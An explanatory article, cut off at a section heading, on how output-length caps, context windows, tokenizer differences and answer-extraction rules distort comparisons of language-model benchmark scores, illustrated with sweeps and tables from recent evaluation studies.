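# How context-window and output-length limits distort comparisons of language model benchmark scores

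## Context windows, output caps and benchmark scores

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking answers. Researchers and companies give the same questions to several models and compare the share each gets right. Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can handle at once, and whoever runs the benchmark also caps the length of each reply. When a reply reaches either limit, the model stops writing, often before it gives an answer, and the marking software usually counts the question as wrong.

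Both limits are measured in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, each usually a word or part of a word. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) raised one model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 0.08% to 93.18% just by raising the limit on its replies from 8 tokens to 1,024. Hardly anyone would choose an eight-token limit on purpose. A more common problem is a limit that seems generous and is long enough for one model's replies but cuts off another's.

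### From prompt to score

In a school math question, a teacher buys 7 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 19 pens. How many are left? The answer is 65.

To build the prompt, evaluation software adds instructions to the question. It may also include a few solved examples, and it typically tells the model to give the final number in a recognisable form, such as after four hash signs. A tokenizer then converts the prompt into tokens. Each model family has its own tokenizer, so the same prompt can contain a different number of tokens for different models.

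The model generates its response one token at a time, and each new token joins the text from which the model produces the next. Generation ends when the model produces a token that marks the end of its response, when the text matches a stop sequence (a string that the evaluator chose in advance), or when the response reaches a limit, which is called truncation. Services that run models usually return a stop reason, a record of why generation ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, lists `end_turn` for a response that finished naturally, `stop_sequence` for a match, and separate values for the two length limits, `max_tokens` and `model_context_window_exceeded`. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, illustrates truncation with a response whose finish reason is "length". The prompt has 4,206 tokens and the response has exactly 4,096,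 which strongly suggests that the response hit the output cap rather than the context window.

The extractor, often a short pattern-matching rule, then looks for the answer in the generated text. The software normalizes the extracted answer, so that "$65", "65.0" and "65" all count as the same number, and a scorer compares it with the correct answer. The choice of extractor can change the score substantially even when no response is cut off. Verma applied three extraction rules to the same set of responses to 1,319 problems. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.37%, taking the number after the hash signs gave 87.87%, and a looser search for phrases like "the answer is" gave 54.59%, because it sometimes picked up intermediate arithmetic.

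Suppose a limit stops the pen calculation just after the model has written that 7 times 12 is 84. An extractor that needs the marker finds nothing, while one that takes the last number returns 84. Either way, the scorer records a zero that looks the same as one for bad arithmetic. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), a paper on how reliably researchers can label problems as too hard for a model, reports that in one setup extraction failed on 9.8% of responses with a limit of 1,024 tokens and on 3.3% with a limit of 5,120. Almost all the failures at the lower limit were truncated responses.

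The truncation rate is the share of all responses that a limit cut off. In that experiment it fell from 9.6% to 3.2%, closely tracking the drop in extraction failures. Without this rate, a reader of the final score cannot tell how many zeros come from the model's own errors and how many from the limit.

### How much room a response has

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes it as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. The prompt, instructions, images, tool descriptions and any reasoning the model does before answering all count toward this limit. Current Claude models have windows of either 200,000 or 1 million tokens.

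The output cap is the largest number of tokens that the evaluator lets a model generate for one response. The setting is called `max_new_tokens` in Hugging Face's software and `max_tokens` in the inference engine vLLM. OpenAI uses `max_output_tokens`, `max_completion_tokens` or `max_tokens`, depending on the interface and the model. A model can finish its response before reaching the cap. When Verma raised a cap from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the mean response grew only from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens.

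Since the prompt and the response share the window, the room for a response is the smaller of two numbers:

room for output = min(output cap, context window − prompt length)

vLLM contains this rule almost word for word, in a function that subtracts the prompt length from the window and returns the minimum of the result, the requested cap and any other limits in force. Say the window is 4,096 tokens, the prompt takes 3,000 and the evaluator has set a cap of 2,048. The window has 1,096 tokens left, so the response can run to 1,096 tokens and the cap never comes into play. The settings file still reads 2,048.

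| Context window | Prompt | Output cap | Room for output | Limit reached first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 3,000 | 2,048 | 1,096 | window |
| 8,192 | 3,000 | 2,048 | 2,048 | cap |
| 200,000 | 190,000 | 32,000 | 10,000 | window |
| 1,000,000 | 190,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 | cap |

The provider may also set its own maximum output length. Anthropic allows at most 128,000 output tokens in a single ordinary request to its models with 1-million-token windows, however much of the window is free. When the prompt and the cap add up to more than the window, some services refuse the request instead of silently reducing the room for output. *Clarification for max_tokens*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the error from a model with a 4,096-token window. The user had sent 62 tokens and asked for up to 4,095 more, 4,157 in total. Older Claude models also return an error, whereas those from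 the 4.5 generation onward accept the request and stop if the response fills the window. A refusal is less convenient for an evaluator but probably safer, since an error is harder to overlook than a slightly shorter response.

### When answers were a letter or a phrase

Small output caps were once sensible because many benchmarks asked only for a label, a letter or a few words copied from a passage. As Verma notes, such answers fit easily within a small limit. Current models still give short answers when the prompt demands them. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) is a benchmark of 200 multiple-choice questions built around a program for simulating water chemistry. When the prompt asked for the answer alone, GPT-5.4 used 1,200 output tokens for the whole set and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 1,600. Those totals average six and eight tokens per question, which is within a cap of 16.

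When asked to reason step by step, GPT-5.4 used 55,627 tokens, or about 278 a question, and Claude Opus 4.6 used 225,396, or about 1,127 a question. A cap of 512 tokens would fit the average GPT-5.4 response but less than half of the average Claude response. The questions were still multiple choice, so a benchmark's format is a poor guide to the cap it needs. The prompt can also be a poor guide, since Claude Opus 4.6 used about 528 tokens a question when asked for the answer alone, because its extended thinking was on by default.

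Output lengths grew quickly, according to records from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged roughly 100 output tokens per question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, averaged about 590 in its ordinary mode and about 13,000 with extended thinking. A cap chosen for GPT-3.5 Turbo would have stopped Claude 3.7 Sonnet near the start of its extended thinking.

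### How the same setting can favour one model

A confound is a factor, other than the one being studied, that differs between the things compared and affects the result. If one class takes an exam in a quiet hall and another takes it next to a building site, the noise is a confound, and the difference in marks no longer reflects only what the pupils know.

This concern is part of a wider one about construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains as whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Nobody can observe a model's mathematical ability directly, only its scores on particular questions under particular conditions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) compares errors caused by outside circumstances to those of a tired test-taker. Errors from tiredness may average out over many people and days, but errors from a cap that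 repeatedly cuts off the model with longer responses do not. Adding more questions only makes the wrong difference between models look more precise.

An output cap affects a benchmark score by cutting off responses, and how often this happens depends on the model as well as the cap. Giving every model the same cap therefore does not ensure that it affects their scores equally.

Models differ widely in how much they write. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran a set of everyday tasks on many models each day in the second half of August 2026. Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K2 reached similar accuracy, but Claude Fable 5 averaged under 1,000 output tokens and Kimi K2 over 3,000. Command A+ used more than 10,000 and scored only 47%. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) removed the usual budget so that 26 models could write without limit on the same 50 tasks.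 Total output ranged from 187,000 to 1.59 million tokens, an 8.5-fold spread. The rank correlation between output and score was 0.59, and the six runs with the least output scored clearly lower than the rest. Still, the correlation was loose enough that a tight cap would have penalized some models more for writing at length than for lacking ability. A single model's output length can also vary, since OpenAI offers settings for verbosity and reasoning effort that change how much its models produce.

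When models share an output cap, those that write longer responses tend to be truncated more often. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in generated text, gave each model up to 7,168 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash hit the cap in 12–13% of its responses, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, whose responses to the same prompts were a half to a third as long, never did. A higher cap would not have helped all of the truncated responses, because some had fallen into loops that repeated a single character until the cap ended them. Truncation rates can differ even among closely related models. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) found that a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of the responses from one small model, but 12.2% and 2.0% of those from two versions of it that had received further training.

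Tokenizers also differ in how much text they fit into a token. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, ran ten tokenizers over eight kinds of text and counted the characters per token. For most kinds of text, the most and least compact tokenizers were about 20–50% apart; for strings of digits and for emoji, the gap was 100%. The same token cap therefore allows different amounts of text for different models. Prompt lengths differ too, and a small difference there can cause a proportionally larger one in the room left in the context window. If a second tokenizer needs 20% more tokens for the 3,000-token prompt in the earlier example, the prompt takes 3,600 tokens, and the room left in a 4,096-token window drops from 1,096 tokens to 496.

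Context windows also differ, as the table above shows. Given the same prompt and output cap, the model with the 200,000-token window has 10,000 tokens left for its answer, while the model with the larger window has 32,000. This difference matters only on benchmarks with long prompts, where the window can decide the result by cutting off an answer before it reaches the cap.

### Two questions a score can answer

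Two hypothetical models would each solve 80 of 100 problems with no output cap. The first always finishes within 1,500 tokens, but the second needs more than 2,048 tokens for 25 of the problems it would solve. With a cap of 2,048 tokens and truncated responses marked wrong, the first scores 80 and the second scores 55.

Whether the second model is worse depends on what the score is meant to measure. The two models are equally able to solve the problems given enough room, so the 25-point gap is an artefact of the cap if the aim is to measure that ability. If the aim is to measure what a model can solve within 2,048 tokens, the gap is real and the first model is better. Someone who wants to know what AI systems are capable of needs a comparison without the cap, while a company that pays by the token, or whose customers are waiting for a reply, may care more about performance within it.

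Yang explicitly takes the second view and treats the token limit as part of what the experiment estimates, so the same pair of models has a different true result at each limit. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues made a similar choice, but with time instead of tokens. They count a response as a failure if it takes more than five minutes, because a model that slow on a simple task may not be much use. Kimi K2.6 failed this way 8% of the time. Since the time limit is stated, readers can judge for themselves whether it is reasonable. When a table prints the 55 without its limit, readers can mistake it for an answer to the first question.

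No output cap guarantees that every response will finish, because a response stuck in a loop will fill any cap and every model's context window is finite. In practice, an evaluator can only raise the cap until the score stops changing noticeably, and the cap at which that happens differs from one model to the next.

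## How an output cap turns unfinished answers into wrong ones

The cleanest way to measure a cap's effect on a score is to change only the cap. Verma did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a widely used set of school math word problems. Every run used the same prompts and the same extraction rule, with the model's thinking mode off. Every run also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

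| Output cap (tokens) | Scored correct | Truncated | Finished | Correct despite truncation, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.08% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 1.36% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 3.95% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% | 40.8% | 10.75% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% | 97.0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0% |

The first three columns are Verma's, and the other two follow from them by subtraction.

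Almost all of the 93-point rise happens between 128 and 512 tokens. Under greedy decoding, the response produced with a low cap should be just the opening of the one produced with a high cap, so the "finished" column also roughly shows how long the responses are. Fewer than 1% fit into 128 tokens. Another 40% need between 129 and 256, 56% need between 257 and 512, and 3% need more. Halving the cap from 1,024 to 512 therefore lowers the score by only 1.14 points, while halving it again lowers it by 40.49.

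Verma saw the same jump in a separate experiment, which compared two software components for computing attention on 256 of the problems. With a cap of 256 tokens, the model scored 53.1% with one component and 54.7% with the other; with a cap of 512, it scored 90.2% and 92.6%. The repeated jump is unlikely to be a fluke of the main sweep, but it is little evidence about other models because both experiments used Qwen3-8B.

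With a 1,024-token cap, a zero nearly always means the model finished its response and got the problem wrong. It missed 90 problems, and at most three of its responses hit the cap, so at least 87 of the misses were finished responses. With a 256-token cap, it missed 639 problems, most of them because the cap cut off its response.

### Truncated responses that still score

In the 256-token row, only 40.8% of the responses (538) finished, yet 51.55% (680) were scored as correct. Even if every finished response was right, 142 of the correct scores, or 10.75 percentage points, came from responses that the cap had cut off.

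The score has two parts:

score = (1 − t) × a_finished + t × a_truncated

Here t is the truncation rate, a_finished is the share of finished responses that score as correct, and a_truncated is the same share for truncated responses. At 256 tokens, at least 142 of the 781 truncated responses must have scored as correct, so a_truncated was at least 18%. If a_truncated were zero, no score could exceed the share of responses that finished.

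The run at 1,024 tokens also gives an upper limit on how many truncated responses were correct. A response that finishes within 256 tokens should be the same under both caps, and the model got only 90 problems wrong at 1,024, so at most 90 of the 538 finished responses were wrong. Therefore, at most 232 of the truncated responses (30%) were correct, and at least 549 of the 639 zeros at 256 tokens came from truncated responses.

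A cut-off response can still earn a point. In the earlier pen problem, suppose the cap falls just after the model has written "84 − 19 = 65". An extractor that takes the last number returns 65, which is correct, while one that requires the four hash signs returns nothing. If the cap falls during a closing remark after the marked answer, both extractors return 65. Verma did find responses that continued after the marker. Some points are presumably due to luck. With a cap of 16 tokens, too short for most working, the model still scored on 18 problems, perhaps because the answer matched a number in the opening words.

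The cap therefore sets where the text ends, and the extractor determines whether an answer cut off there loses a point. Two evaluators with the same cap and the same truncation rate can report different scores because one extractor recovers more answers from unfinished text. It is hard to tell how lenient the extraction rule in this sweep was. Verma calls it "strict", but the 92.04% at 512 tokens matches none of the scores from the three extraction rules described earlier, which the book compares on the same model at the same cap.

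Some evaluators decide in advance how to score truncated responses. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026) gives zero to every response that reaches the cap, whatever it contains. *CaseScope* (2026), a benchmark of diagnosis from pathology images, parses truncated responses as they are and uses a second language model to look for the chosen option in unclear ones.

A strict scoring rule can fail a response that already contains the full correct answer. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models for quantities such as a duration after the facts in a text had changed. A response counted as correct only if it gave the right number and unit in the right format and the model stopped on its own. In one condition, which blocked access to an earlier record, two Gemma 4 models hit a 256-token cap in 117 of 120 answers. In 103 of those, they gave the complete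 correct quantity and then kept writing without offering a second answer, and all 103 were scored as failures. This scoring is defensible as a measure of whether a model can deliver a clean answer, but it would badly mislead a reader who took it as a measure of whether the models knew the quantity.

### The plateau

In a second sweep over the same problems, Verma went to higher caps and recorded how many tokens the model actually used.

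| Output cap (tokens) | Scored correct | Mean tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 51.55% | 235.0 |
| 512 | 91.96% | 286.3 |
| 1,024 | 93.25% | 290.4 |
| 2,048 | 93.25% | 290.7 |
| 4,096 | 93.18% | 293.3 |

The score is flat at caps of 1,024 tokens and above. The range where raising the cap no longer noticeably changes the score is called the plateau. For this model on these problems, it begins between 512 and 1,024 tokens.

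On a subset of 512 problems, raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens turned 197 wrong answers into right ones and no right answers into wrong ones. The book describes the decoding in this comparison as greedy in one place and sampled in another. If it was sampled, some answers would have changed by chance, but a few of those changes should have been from right to wrong, and none were.

Above the boundary, 7 of 1,319 answers changed when the cap rose from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. One correct answer became wrong, and the other six changes did not affect the score. The cap probably had little to do with these changes. In the first sweep, only two or three responses were long enough to reach 1,024 tokens, and a higher cap cannot directly affect a response that had already finished. Greedy decoding is also not perfectly repeatable, because tiny numerical differences between runs can change which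 of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. When Verma reran an identical set-up, about 0.86% of the responses had different text, which is more than the 0.53% of answers that changed here. The two sweeps also differ by one problem at both 512 and 1,024 tokens, so a one-problem difference between caps is not meaningful.

Where the plateau begins depends on both the model and the task. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) varied the output cap for models that reason at length before answering, using problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. Qwen3-235B-A22B's score stopped rising after about 48,000 tokens. The two gpt-oss models and DeepSeek-R1-0528 were still improving at their highest caps, so the experiment did not find their plateaus. A cap of 1,024 tokens, which is ample for Qwen3-8B on school mathematics,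 would be far too low for these problems.

### Why a cap is not the same as tokens used

A cap shortens only responses that would otherwise exceed it. In the second sweep, the largest cap was 16 times the smallest, but mean use rose by only about a quarter, from 235.0 to 293.3 tokens. Budgeting in proportion to the cap would therefore greatly overestimate the cost.

The mean can hide a few very long responses, though. The mean response is 2.9 tokens longer with a cap of 4,096 tokens than with a cap of 1,024, which comes to about 3,800 more tokens over all 1,319 problems. A single response would add roughly that many by running on to the 4,096-token cap. Verma mentions this risk but did not measure it.

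Chen reports response lengths under a high cap of 65,536 tokens. Three models each answered all 500 problems in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, 30 times. Llama-3.3-70B's median response was 463 tokens long, and 99% of its responses stayed within about 2,000 tokens. Six of its 15,000 responses reached the cap, adding only about 26 tokens to the mean length.

The six responses made up a far larger share of the computation, about 60.2% of the model's total. Chen estimates this using the square of a response's length as a rough measure of computation, because each new token takes more work the more text comes before it. The run also spent 53.9% of its time on its last 11 requests. A fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, slowed to about 1.2 requests a minute, and Chen stopped its run after three hours. A very high cap adds little to the average number of tokens, but a few responses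 that never end can delay an entire evaluation.

### When a higher cap does not help

Raising the output cap improves a score only when a truncated response would then finish with a correct answer that the extractor had not already found. Even in Verma's first sweep, the gain shrinks as the cap rises. Raising the cap from 256 to 512 tokens let about 741 more responses finish and added 534 correct answers. Raising it from 512 to 1,024 let about 37 more finish and added 15. Some of the 37 may already have been marked correct while truncated, but the longest responses were probably also on problems the model was getting wrong.

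In several experiments, a higher cap made almost no difference. Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *REST*, put several problems into one prompt and asked the model to answer them one by one, normally with a cap of about 32,000 tokens. Truncation was a notable type of error, so they tried a cap of about 128,000 on two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on its outputs), with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. In a separate test at the original cap, they extracted the answers with a language model instead of their rule-based extractor. The table gives the original scores in percent and the changes in percentage points.

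| Benchmark | 7B score | 7B, cap of 128K | 7B, other extractor | 32B score | 32B, cap of 128K | 32B, other extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.06 | +0.31 | +0.94 | 95.50 | +0.12 | +0.33 |
| MATH500 | 66.75 | −0.92 | +3.84 | 88.97 | +0.74 | +3.21 |
| AMC23 | 36.06 | +0.60 | +4.99 | 86.24 | +0.53 | +1.24 |
| AIME24 | 16.53 | −0.36 | +1.79 | 52.51 | +0.24 | +1.12 |
| AIME25 | 11.37 | +0.36 | +2.79 | 33.83 | +0.04 | +0.56 |

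Quadrupling the cap changed each score by less than a point, and the smaller model's gains and losses cancel out. Changing the extractor had a larger effect in all ten cases.

The models may still have run out of room often. For Light-R1-7B, a further-trained version of the 7B model, truncation and endless repetition accounted for 48.9% of the errors on AIME24, a set of difficult competition problems. The repetition is probably why the extra room helped so little. Pan and colleagues found that models also often failed well within the cap, by skipping a question or making a reasoning mistake.

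They also suggest that long reasoning on the first question leaves too little room for the later ones. The 128K result is hard to reconcile with that explanation, at least for the two models they tested, because quadrupling the room should have eased any shortage. The experiment did not test caps below 32K, where the same models might well lose points.

In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained many versions of a model with different length penalties and often found that accuracy rose with average response length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. To test whether the versions with the longest responses did worse only because they were cut off by the 32K-token limit on prompt and response together, they re-evaluated one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, at 64K on four mathematics benchmarks. The pattern persisted.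 Truncation rates barely changed, because most responses that passed 32K tokens also passed 64K.

If doubling the cap leaves the truncation rate unchanged, the truncated responses would probably never end. When Verma doubled the cap from 256 to 512 tokens, the rate fell from 59.2% to 3.0%, as one would expect if the responses only needed a little more space. The check that found a stable rate covers only one model with 1.5 billion parameters, however, and small models may be especially prone to endless responses. Pan and colleagues found repetition and truncation to be rare in the full-size DeepSeek-R1.

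Chen found that 31 of 45,000 responses hit the cap, and that 25 of those ended in an exactly repeating pattern. Even if all 31 would have been right with more room, no model's score would have risen by more than about 0.11 points. This figure is an upper bound because, as Chen points out, an evaluator can shorten saved responses to see what a smaller cap would have lost, but cannot use them to see what a larger one would have recovered.

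Repetition can also be concentrated in one model. In *CaseScope*, 17.6% of MedGemma-1.5-4B's responses reached a cap of 1,024 tokens, and many of these were repetitive. The other models without a reasoning mode reached it in only 36 of 288,260 responses.

Scores on short-answer tasks can be insensitive to the output cap because the answers often fit even under a low one. Zhou and colleagues took the saved greedy responses of five models on five sets of tasks and scored them as if the cap had been 40, 128 or 256 tokens. Every item had the same result at 40 tokens as at 256. In most cases the answer was short enough to fit either way, but Gemma 4 26B-A4B often ran over. On questions about novels, where it had to choose between supplied answers, 248 of its 348 responses (71%) were longer than 40 tokens and 60 (17%) reached 256. It still had 84 correct answers at both caps, apparently because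 the responses that gained room to finish broke the rules for a valid answer. In one of the three conditions, 63 of 116 responses failed on format even with the 256-token cap.

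## Caps shared by reasoning and answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and both usually count toward the same output cap. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, a model that uses 900 for reasoning has at most 124 left for its answer. A model that needs 1,100 tokens for reasoning reaches the cap before it starts its answer.

Verma ran the Qwen3-8B sweeps with thinking mode off. In a separate run with thinking on and a cap of 256 tokens, the reasoning used all 256 tokens in every response, so none reached a final answer. Accuracy was still 8.4%, presumably because the extractor sometimes found the right number among the intermediate steps. With thinking off, accuracy at the same cap was 51.55%, but Verma warns against comparing such runs as though both left equal room for an answer.

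### Reasoning tokens in commercial interfaces

An evaluator who runs an open-weight model can read the unfinished reasoning and see what went wrong, but commercial services often hide it. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, introduces reasoning tokens as an addition to input and output tokens, but they count toward the output cap. *Limiting maximum number of reasoning tokens*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's advice that `max_output_tokens` limits the total of reasoning and final answer.

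OpenAI renamed its `max_tokens` setting to `max_completion_tokens` because the o1 series generated reasoning that developers couldn't see. Atty explained for the company, in *Why was max_tokens changed to max_completion_tokens?*, that `max_tokens` had meant both the number of tokens a model generated and the number the developer received. With o1, those numbers were no longer equal. Some programs relied on their being equal, so OpenAI made developers opt in to the new behaviour by using the new name.

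When reasoning and the answer share a cap, a response can reach it without containing any visible text, and an empty response normally scores zero. In *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API*, a developer describes a prompt that needed complex reasoning and returned nothing. The empty responses always used exactly 2,048 output tokens, which turned out to be a default limit.

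### Measuring the loss

In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how a cap shared by reasoning and answer affects accuracy. They mainly tested Qwen3-8B because its thinking mode can be turned on or off with the same weights. Both modes had the same cap on total output and used greedy decoding. When the reasoning hit the cap, the software searched the unfinished text for a marked answer and, if it found none, took the last number. The "tax" at a given cap is the accuracy with thinking off minus the accuracy with thinking on.

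| Problems | Output cap | Thinking off | Thinking on | Tax (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | 87.5% | 18.0% | 69.5 |
| GSM8K | 512 | 93.1% | 56.9% | 36.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, five tasks | 512 | 66.4% | 45.8% | 20.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, five tasks | 1,024 | 75.1% | 73.6% | 1.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, five tasks | 2,048 | 75.1% | 86.0% | −11.0 |
| MATH-500 | 2,048 | 68.4% | 54.8% | 13.6 |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | 68.6% | 71.0% | −2.4 |

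BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of reasoning tasks, and the five used here cover logic, dates, causation and object tracking. Small mismatches in the last column come from rounding.

The first row differs widely from Verma's result for the same model, problems and cap with thinking off (87.5% against 51.55%). The mean response length was 146 tokens in one experiment and 235 in the other. Different prompts are the likely reason.

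Truncation causes most of the accuracy loss from thinking under a shared cap. On GSM8K, 98.6% of the thinking responses hit the cap when it was 256 tokens, and 62.6% did when it was 512. The previous section's formula, which splits a score between finished and truncated responses, applies here too.

At a cap of 512 tokens, 37.4% of responses finished, and 99.0% of those were correct, compared with 31.8% of the truncated ones. Overall accuracy is therefore 0.374 × 0.990 + 0.626 × 0.318 = 0.569, which matches the score in the table. This match doesn't support any theory, because the equation holds by definition.

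Responses that finish early are mostly on easy problems, so the 99.0% figure does not mean that the model would solve nearly every problem with thinking if it had enough tokens. On MATH-500, only one response (0.2%) finished within a cap of 1,024 tokens, and it was correct. With a cap of 2,048, 17.8% of responses finished, and 78.7% of those were correct.

The 31.8% figure depends heavily on the extractor. Without the fallback rules, the GSM8K score at 512 tokens would drop from 56.9% to below 6%. That is much less than the share of responses that finished, so a strict extractor would also have marked many complete responses wrong.

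### The cap at which thinking starts to win

As the cap rises, more reasoning finishes and the tax shrinks. The crossover is the cap b* at which both modes score the same. Setting the two accuracies equal and solving for F(b*), the share of thinking responses that finish within that cap, gives:

F(b*) = (a_off − a_truncated) / (a_finished − a_truncated)

Here a_off is the accuracy with thinking off, and the other two terms are the accuracies of finished and truncated responses with thinking on. If truncated responses are almost never correct, the break-even share of finished responses is roughly a_off / a_finished. For Qwen3.5-27B on GSM8K, that is 0.955 / 0.990, so about 97% of responses must finish before thinking improves accuracy. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B matched its thinking-off accuracy on GSM8K at a cap of 2,048 tokens, where about 93% of its responses finished. It used 744 tokens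 per problem with thinking on and 153 with it off.

Harder problems usually need longer reasoning, which raises the crossover. On MATH-500 it lies between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. With thinking on and a cap of 2,048 tokens, accuracy fell from 81.4% on the easiest of the benchmark's five difficulty levels to 21.6% on the hardest. Those figures come from a run on different hardware that scored 44.0% overall, compared with 54.8% in the table, so the exact size of the accuracy loss on MATH-500 is uncertain.

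Difficulty is only part of the explanation, though. With thinking off, the model found the BIG-Bench Hard tasks harder than GSM8K, yet at a 2,048-token cap, thinking was clearly ahead on those tasks and only even on GSM8K. The formula suggests that this is because the non-thinking score was lower on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, so only about 79% of thinking responses had to finish to match it. Results also varied by task. Thinking was already ahead at 1,024 tokens on date questions and true-or-false expressions, but it was still 3.7 points behind at 2,048 on causal judgement.

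Nie and colleagues also argue that the tax grows with model size. At 512 tokens on GSM8K, it was 36.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 77.7 for Qwen3.5-9B and 77.1 for Qwen3.5-27B. Only 0.7% of the largest model's responses finished within that limit. Even at 4,096 tokens, the model scored 87.5% with thinking and 98.0% without.

The evidence for size as the cause is weak. The 8B model belongs to an older generation than the other two, and the tax did not grow between 9B and 27B. The same paper also ran a smaller test, of 120 problems, on Qwen3-32B, which is four times the size of Qwen3-8B but from the same generation. Its tax at 512 tokens was 38.3 points, about the same as the 8B model's. The newer generation's longer reasoning seems a better explanation, since the median length was 540 tokens for Qwen3-8B and 993 for Qwen3.5-9B.

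### Giving the answer its own budget

One remedy for reasoning that crowds out the answer is to give each its own token budget. Nie and colleagues first had the model try each problem with thinking off. If that response hit its cap, the model started again with thinking on. If the reasoning also hit its cap, they gave the unfinished reasoning back to the model with thinking off and allowed extra tokens for an answer. The baseline was the same except that it skipped this last step and scored whatever the unfinished reasoning contained.

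| Model and problems | Cap on reasoning | Shared budget | Separate budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 512 | 85.97% | 91.43% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 2,048 | 55.0% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 4,096 | 71.8% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, 200 MATH-500 problems, mean of three runs | 4,096 | 45.0% | 79.5% |

The gain is largest when most of the reasoning fails to finish. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-8B hit the cap on 91.2% of the MATH-500 problems that went on to the thinking stage, compared with 55.3% at 4,096. The 27B model's gain is striking, but its shared-budget scores were reconstructed from server logs.

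Even when separate budgets for reasoning and answer recover the loss, thinking may not improve the score. With reasoning capped at 2,048 tokens, the model scored 67.2% with separate budgets, slightly less than the 68.4% it scored with thinking off. Separate budgets gave a clearly higher score only at 4,096 tokens, with 74.0% against 68.6%.

Failing to switch from reasoning to answering may be a bigger problem than running short of tokens. Nie and colleagues looked at 64 MATH-500 problems on which the model was still reasoning at 4,096 tokens. The extractor found the correct answer in 37.5% of the unfinished texts, but when the model was asked to answer with thinking off, it got 68.8% right. Another 512 tokens of thinking would have finished almost none of the problems, so Nie and colleagues attribute the gain more to the switch than to the extra tokens. However, asking for an answer also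 changed the prompt and the context, and the experiment cannot separate those effects.

A model can score lower with very short reasoning than with none. On GSM8K, a model scored 67.6% when its thinking was capped at 256 tokens and it was then asked for an answer, compared with 87.0% with thinking off. The reasoning averaged 255 tokens and the whole response 263, which leaves about 8 for the answer. With thinking off, the model wrote 147 tokens on average, enough for a complete calculation. The unfinished reasoning may have misled the model, or the model may have answered without doing the remaining work.

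In a further test, which reserved the last 256 of 512 tokens for the answer, the model scored 56.0%, the same as in the ordinary 512-token run. Nie and colleagues conclude that short reasoning is too poor to help. However, the two runs also match in mean length and in the share of responses that hit the cap, which would be very unlikely if the reservation had changed how the model generated its responses.

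### Cutting the response and scoring what is there

Experiments on limited reasoning intervene in three different ways, and their results are easy to confuse.

| Intervention | What the model receives | What counts as the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the response | No warning; generation stops | Anything the extractor finds in the text so far |
| Cut the reasoning and ask | Its unfinished reasoning and a request to answer | The new answer |
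| State a budget or set an effort level | An instruction or setting before it starts | The answer the model gives when it stops, if no cap cuts it off |

An ordinary output cap cuts off any response that reaches it. Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Chains*, seem to have used this kind of cap on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. They told each model to reason in code, in comments, in both, in ordinary steps or not at all. They measured how many tokens each condition used without a limit, then capped the output at 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number.

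At the 50% cap, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% with ordinary reasoning and 53% with none. At the 30% cap, it scored 7% with reasoning and 47% without. Gemini 3 Flash scored 17% with reasoning at the 10% cap and 67% without. Grok 4.1 was far less sensitive to the cap, scoring 83% with reasoning at 10%. All of these percentages match whole numbers of problems out of 30, the number in one year of the AIME competition, so each problem is probably worth 3.3 points.

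Su and colleagues infer that incomplete reasoning misleads models. A simpler possible explanation is that the models reached the token cap before they answered. The researchers mention models being forced to answer from an unfinished state, but their method section describes only a token limit, so it is unclear whether they prompted the models for an answer after the cutoff.

The caps also differ in tokens, because each is a share of that condition's own response length. Half of a long chain of reasoning could be thousands of tokens, while half of a direct answer could be only a few. A bare answer cut to a tenth of its length could hardly score 67%, so either the cap did not apply to the no-reasoning condition or its responses were longer than bare answers.

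### Cutting the reasoning and asking for an answer

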